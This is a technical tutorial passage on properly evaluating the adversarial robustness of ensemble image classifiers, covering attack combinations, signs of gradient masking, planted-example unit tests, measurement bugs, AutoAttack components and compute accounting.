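The first step matters because nobody can refute a claim that does not specify the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The defender may still keep a small secret, if it is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it. The member that a randomised ensemble picks afresh for each query counts as such a secret, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the actual output with the expected one.

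Attacking each member separately shows how robust the best one is, and the ensemble has to be more robust than that. The inputs made for each member can also be used to test the direct attack on the ensemble, with little extra compute. If one of them fools the ensemble on an image where the direct attack failed, the direct attack missed an adversarial example.

The fifth step often lowers the result more than any single attack does. Suppose that an ensemble classifies ten images correctly and a tester runs three attacks:

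| Images | PGD on the summed logits | Attack on the weakest member | Gradient-free search | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | fooled | fooled | fooled | fooled |
| 4 | fooled | right | right | fooled |
| 5, 6 | right | fooled | right | fooled |
| 7 | right | right | fooled | fooled |
| 8, 9, 10 | right | right | right | right |
| Robust accuracy | 60% | 50% | 60% | 30% |

The best single attack gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but seven of the ten images have a known adversarial example, so the true robust accuracy is at most 30%. An attack that looks weak on its own can still be useful if it succeeds on images where the other attacks fail.

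Randomised ensembles need an extra check, because repeated attempts can succeed by luck. If an ensemble answers correctly 90% of the time on an input, 20 tries have an 88% chance of producing at least one wrong answer. The tester should therefore query each saved input again with fresh random draws and report how often the ensemble is wrong.

### Three ensembles under stronger attacks

The original evaluation of ADP, which trains the members to favour different wrong classes, included three similar attacks, PGD, BIM and MIM, each run for only ten steps. BIM is PGD without the random starting point, and MIM adds momentum. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if one of these attacks fails, the others probably will too, so running all three adds little evidence. They also thought it unlikely that ADP was more robust than a leading adversarially trained model, as it appeared to be in the results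 (30.4% compared with 27.8% for a bound of 0.02).

They then attacked the released ensemble on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 0.01, improving the attack one change at a time:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 48% |
| Step size three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
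| The different attack repeated | 0% |

The first three changes removed 38 of the 48 points and required no knowledge of ensembles. The different attack, called B&B after its inventors, starts from a distant input that the model already misclassifies and follows the decision boundary towards the original image. It made the model misclassify the images on which PGD kept failing.

The second ensemble used error-correcting codes. Each member learned to answer a yes-or-no question about the class, and the ensemble predicted the class whose pattern of answers was closest to the members' outputs. The original paper reported a robust accuracy of 57% at a bound of 0.031. Its code passed the members' outputs through a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm, and the resulting rounding errors probably ruined the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm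 and used a margin-based loss, which reduced robust accuracy to below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points and counted an attack as successful if it succeeded at any step. This reduced robust accuracy to below 5%.

The third, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks that use different levels of numerical precision. PGD on the average of their probabilities reduced its accuracy to 1.5% at a bound of 0.031. The original evaluation had reported 13.5% at 0.1, a bound about three times as large. The attack worked even though averaging only approximates a majority vote, in which the attacker needs to fool just two of the three networks. A tester can therefore try the simplest repair first and build a more complicated attack only if it fails.

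### Signs that the gradient is misleading

An attacker with full access can do anything that a black-box attacker can, and many small steps should work at least as well as one large step. When results contradict these expectations, the attack is probably at fault. Athalye and colleagues list most of the signs below:

| Sign | Usual meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A gradient-free search beats PGD | The ensemble's outputs reveal adversarial examples that its gradient hides | Repair the gradient, then run both again |
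| An attack made on another model beats the direct one | The ensemble's own gradient points the wrong way | Attack a simpler version, such as a plain mean of the members |
| A single gradient step beats PGD | PGD gets stuck at a local maximum of the loss | Add restarts, change the loss or average over any noise |
| Random sampling succeeds where PGD fails | The gradient gives almost no guidance | Look for a step without a useful derivative |
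| More steps keep lowering robust accuracy | The attack has not finished, whether or not the gradient is sound | Add steps or enlarge them until the result settles |
| Success stays well below 100% at a very large bound | The attack fails even where adversarial examples must exist | Fix the attack before reporting results at any bound |

The ensemble with error-correcting codes showed the last sign. Its original evaluation reported nearly 40% accuracy at a bound of 0.5. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, that bound lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey. The ensemble must then give every image the same answer, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy is at most 10%. The original paper cited the fall in accuracy at large bounds as evidence against gradient masking, but accuracy had not fallen far enough to support that claim.

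*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) found another of these signs in the evaluation of Sabre, a non-ensemble defence. Robust accuracy was higher after 100 steps of PGD than after one gradient step. The evaluation also lacked gradient-free attacks, label-only attacks and tests with parts of the defence removed. Removing parts is especially useful for ensembles, because replacing the aggregation rule with a plain mean or switching off the noise can show where the apparent robustness comes from.

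Software can detect some of these problems during the attack. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, proposed six checks, which raise an alarm in these cases:

- The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error.
- The loss varies by at least 10% on average among random points very close to the input.
- The attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a later input that is not one.
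- The best loss improved by at least 1% of its total range during the last ten steps.
- The result fools a substitute model but not the target.
- The attack fails even without a perturbation bound.

The first two checks come before the full attack and use only a few images, because a problem that either one detects would waste the whole run. In the original attack on ADP, the fourth check flagged a problem on every image, and an unlimited attack failed on three of the ten images tested.

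Passing every check does not prove that an ensemble is robust. A majority vote triggers the first check, but an ensemble that averages probabilities may trigger none. Its gradient can be smooth and nonzero while reflecting only one member, and PGD can converge on an input that fools only that member. Triggering a check does not prove that a result is wrong either. The unlimited attack failed on at least two of ten images for each of six published robust models, which is a reason to improve the attack but does not show how far a better one would lower their robust accuracy.

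### When a gradient-free search fails

If a gradient-free search succeeds where PGD fails, the robust accuracy measured with PGD is too high. If the search also fails, the tester learns much less, because the search may be too weak. In the voting ensembles described in the previous section, RayS left robust accuracy five to eight points higher than AutoAttack aimed at the weakest correct member. A tester who had only RayS and a poor gradient attack might have seen that the two roughly agreed and taken this as confirmation that their estimates were right.

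Random testing has the same weakness in an extreme form. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find it quickly.

As a control, the tester can run the search with the same settings and number of queries on a model known to be vulnerable, such as one member without adversarial training. If the search fails there too, its failure on the ensemble is no evidence that the ensemble is robust. Success on the control doesn't show that the search would work on a vulnerable ensemble, because the aggregation rule may hide the progress that guided the search on a single member.

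### Planting adversarial examples

A better control keeps the defence almost unchanged and makes sure that there is something to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, call this a unit test, after the small tests that programmers write for individual pieces of code. For a single network, it works as follows:

1. Take a test image and sample many random perturbations well inside the bound, and one or more at its edge.
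2. Keep every layer of the network except the last, and record the features that the remaining layers compute for each sample.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, one for the original and the inner samples and the other for the samples at the edge.
4. Skip the image if the new layer does not separate the two groups perfectly. Otherwise each edge sample is an adversarial example for the original image.
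5. Run the attack from the evaluation on the modified network, and record whether it finds any adversarial example.
6. Repeat for other images, and compare the success rate with that of random guesses using about as many queries.

Zimmermann and colleagues also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original layer's. Otherwise the test could remove the saturation that made the attack fail.

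An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images and does much better than random guessing. The test is harder when the new boundary is close to the planted examples, because few other inputs then count as adversarial and even a good attack may fail. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. If random guesses do about as well at that point, the attack has not passed.

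The original attacks failed this test for eleven of thirteen published defences. One attack found a planted example only 4% of the time. Its code let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack, so it was attacking a different model from the one being evaluated. Fixing this and increasing the number of steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 100%, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%. The original attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" scored 60% (see the fourth section), which is far below the pass mark by this standard.

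Passing the unit test is necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation. EMPIR's original attack scored 100% on the test, although its evaluation was wrong. The attack moved each image away from the model's predicted class rather than the true class. When the prediction was already wrong, the attack could correct it and raise the measured accuracy. The unit test cannot detect this error because the modified network classifies every original image correctly.

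For an ensemble, the planted examples have to fool the combined prediction. A tester can retrain the last layer of each member and leave the aggregation rule in place, much as Zimmermann and colleagues did for the ensemble with error-correcting codes. Training one new layer on all the members' features would bypass the aggregation rule, which may be what blocks the attack. The three linear members from the second section provide a small test case. Lowering both inputs by 0.6 fools the vote, but PGD on the summed margins never finds this adversarial example.

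Decision trees have no feature layer to reuse, but exact optimisation can serve the same purpose. The tester can run it on a sample of inputs to find which ones have an adversarial example within the bound, then count how many of those inputs the faster search also finds an adversarial example for.

### Mistakes that favour the attacker

Errors can also make a defence look too weak. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) reported robust accuracies of 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100 in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, the first version of their evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere". The last stage of their attack ran PGD in several rounds. They limited the change in each round to 8/255, but measured it from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total change could exceed the bound.

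Fort found the error while trying to reproduce the results. In his test, the largest change to a pixel value grew from 8/255 in the first round to 15.8/255, 23.6/255 and 30.5/255 in the next three. One adversarial image differed from its original by 83/255, more than ten times the 8/255 bound, and the default setting of 20 rounds allowed changes of up to 160/255. The corrected figures, 11% and 14%, are higher but still far below what the defence's designers reported.

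Nothing in the attack's output would have revealed the bug, because the software reported each round as being within the bound. The remedy is to save every adversarial example and run a separate script that shares no code with the attack. For each saved input, the script should check that:

- no value differs from the original test input by more than the bound;
- every value is within the valid range;
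- the real ensemble classifies the original correctly;
- the real ensemble misclassifies the saved input, on fresh draws if it is random.

Saving an image in an ordinary format rounds its values to whole brightness steps, which can change the result. A bound of 0.031 is 7.9 steps, so a change at the limit rounds to 8 steps and exceeds the bound. The saved files should therefore keep full numerical precision.

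Saving inputs also helps with errors that make a defence look stronger than it is. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the last input it reached, even when an earlier one had fooled the model. Saving the first input that fools the model avoids this error.

### Which attacks in a standard suite add anything

AutoAttack reduces the number of settings a tester can get wrong. Its main component, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the perturbation bound and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best input found so far.

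Croce and Hein also replaced the cross-entropy with a loss that large logits cannot saturate. If $z_{(1)}$ is the highest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third-highest, the loss is

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Multiplying every logit by the same number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the loss stays the same. On robust models trained for per-pixel bounds, changing the loss mattered more than the automatic step size. Average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best fixed-step version of PGD and 54.0% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD with the new loss lowered it to 48.5%.

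This loss rescales only the ensemble's combined output, so it cannot restore a member's gradient that vanished before the averaging. It also needs at least three classes, and the targeted version in AutoAttack needs at least four, so neither works on tabular tasks with two classes.

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More?*, measured what each part of AutoAttack contributes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a bound of 8/255. They tested three adversarially trained networks and one network whose defence relies on masked gradients. The table shows the success rate and the average number of forward and backward passes per image for one of the robust networks and for the masked one:

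| Attacks run so far | Robust network | Masked network |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 28.6%, 196 | 64.3%, 142 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD added | 32.2%, 1,440 | 75.6%, 629 |
| FAB added | 32.2%, 3,290 | 75.6%, 1,267 |
| Square Attack added | 32.2%, 6,683 | 86.5%, 1,818 |

Square Attack took half of all the passes on the first robust network and found nothing new, and the results for the other two robust networks were similar. But it raised the success rate on the masked network by almost 11 points. None of the four was an ensemble, but ensembles often mask gradients, so a tester should hesitate to drop Square Attack. Running it first on a small sample would limit the computation. If it succeeds on images where the gradient attacks failed, the gradient probably needs repair.

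Adding more gradient attacks brings little benefit under the usual limit on the change to each pixel. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built suites from a larger pool of attacks and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Under the per-pixel limit, with 12,000 passes per image, their suite was at least as strong as AutoAttack on only 5 of 13 models that they had not used to design it. On average, AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy by 0.2 points more. When they limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, their suite was at least as strong on all 13 models and reduced robust accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. They warn that the suite does not faithfully test defences that mask their gradients, because it contains no gradient-free attacks.

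They also recommend reporting robust accuracy over a range of bounds. When they varied the per-pixel bound, each of ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking. For an ensemble, these results show whether its advantage disappears at larger bounds and whether the attack eventually reaches 100% success.

### Counting the cost

The number of queries or steps does not show how much computing an attack on an ensemble uses. Scionis and colleagues count every forward and backward pass through the model. For an ensemble, it makes sense to count the passes through each member. With five members of equal size, the totals per image are:

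| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest correct member, 100 steps | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| PGD on the summed logits, 100 steps | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| The same, averaged over 20 random draws | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Square Attack, 5,000 queries | 25,000 | 0 | 25,000 |
| Genetic algorithm, 10,000 queries | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |

A genetic algorithm with 10,000 queries uses 50 times as many passes as PGD with 100 steps, since each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass. If the genetic algorithm finds a few more adversarial examples, the tester should check whether PGD with more restarts would have found them with the same number of passes.

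An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computing per prediction as one of its members, so a fair test compares it with a single network that uses as much computing as all five together and has had the same kind of adversarial training. *Strength in Numbers* makes this kind of comparison for pairs of networks (see the previous section).

This baseline also lets the tester compare attacks on the two defences fairly by allowing each the same number of queries. One query to the large network takes as much computing as one query to the ensemble, so both attacks also get the same amount of computing. The tester should still report the best member's robust accuracy to show whether combining the members helped at all. A randomised ensemble runs only one member per query, so its baseline is a single network the size of one member.

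A short test is sometimes enough to reject an ensemble, because the ensemble's measured robust accuracy can only fall as the tester adds attacks. If it is already below that of a single network that has been through the full suite, further attacks on the ensemble cannot reverse the order. This conclusion is safe only if the single network's result is close to its true robustness, so the single network needs as careful a test as the ensemble.
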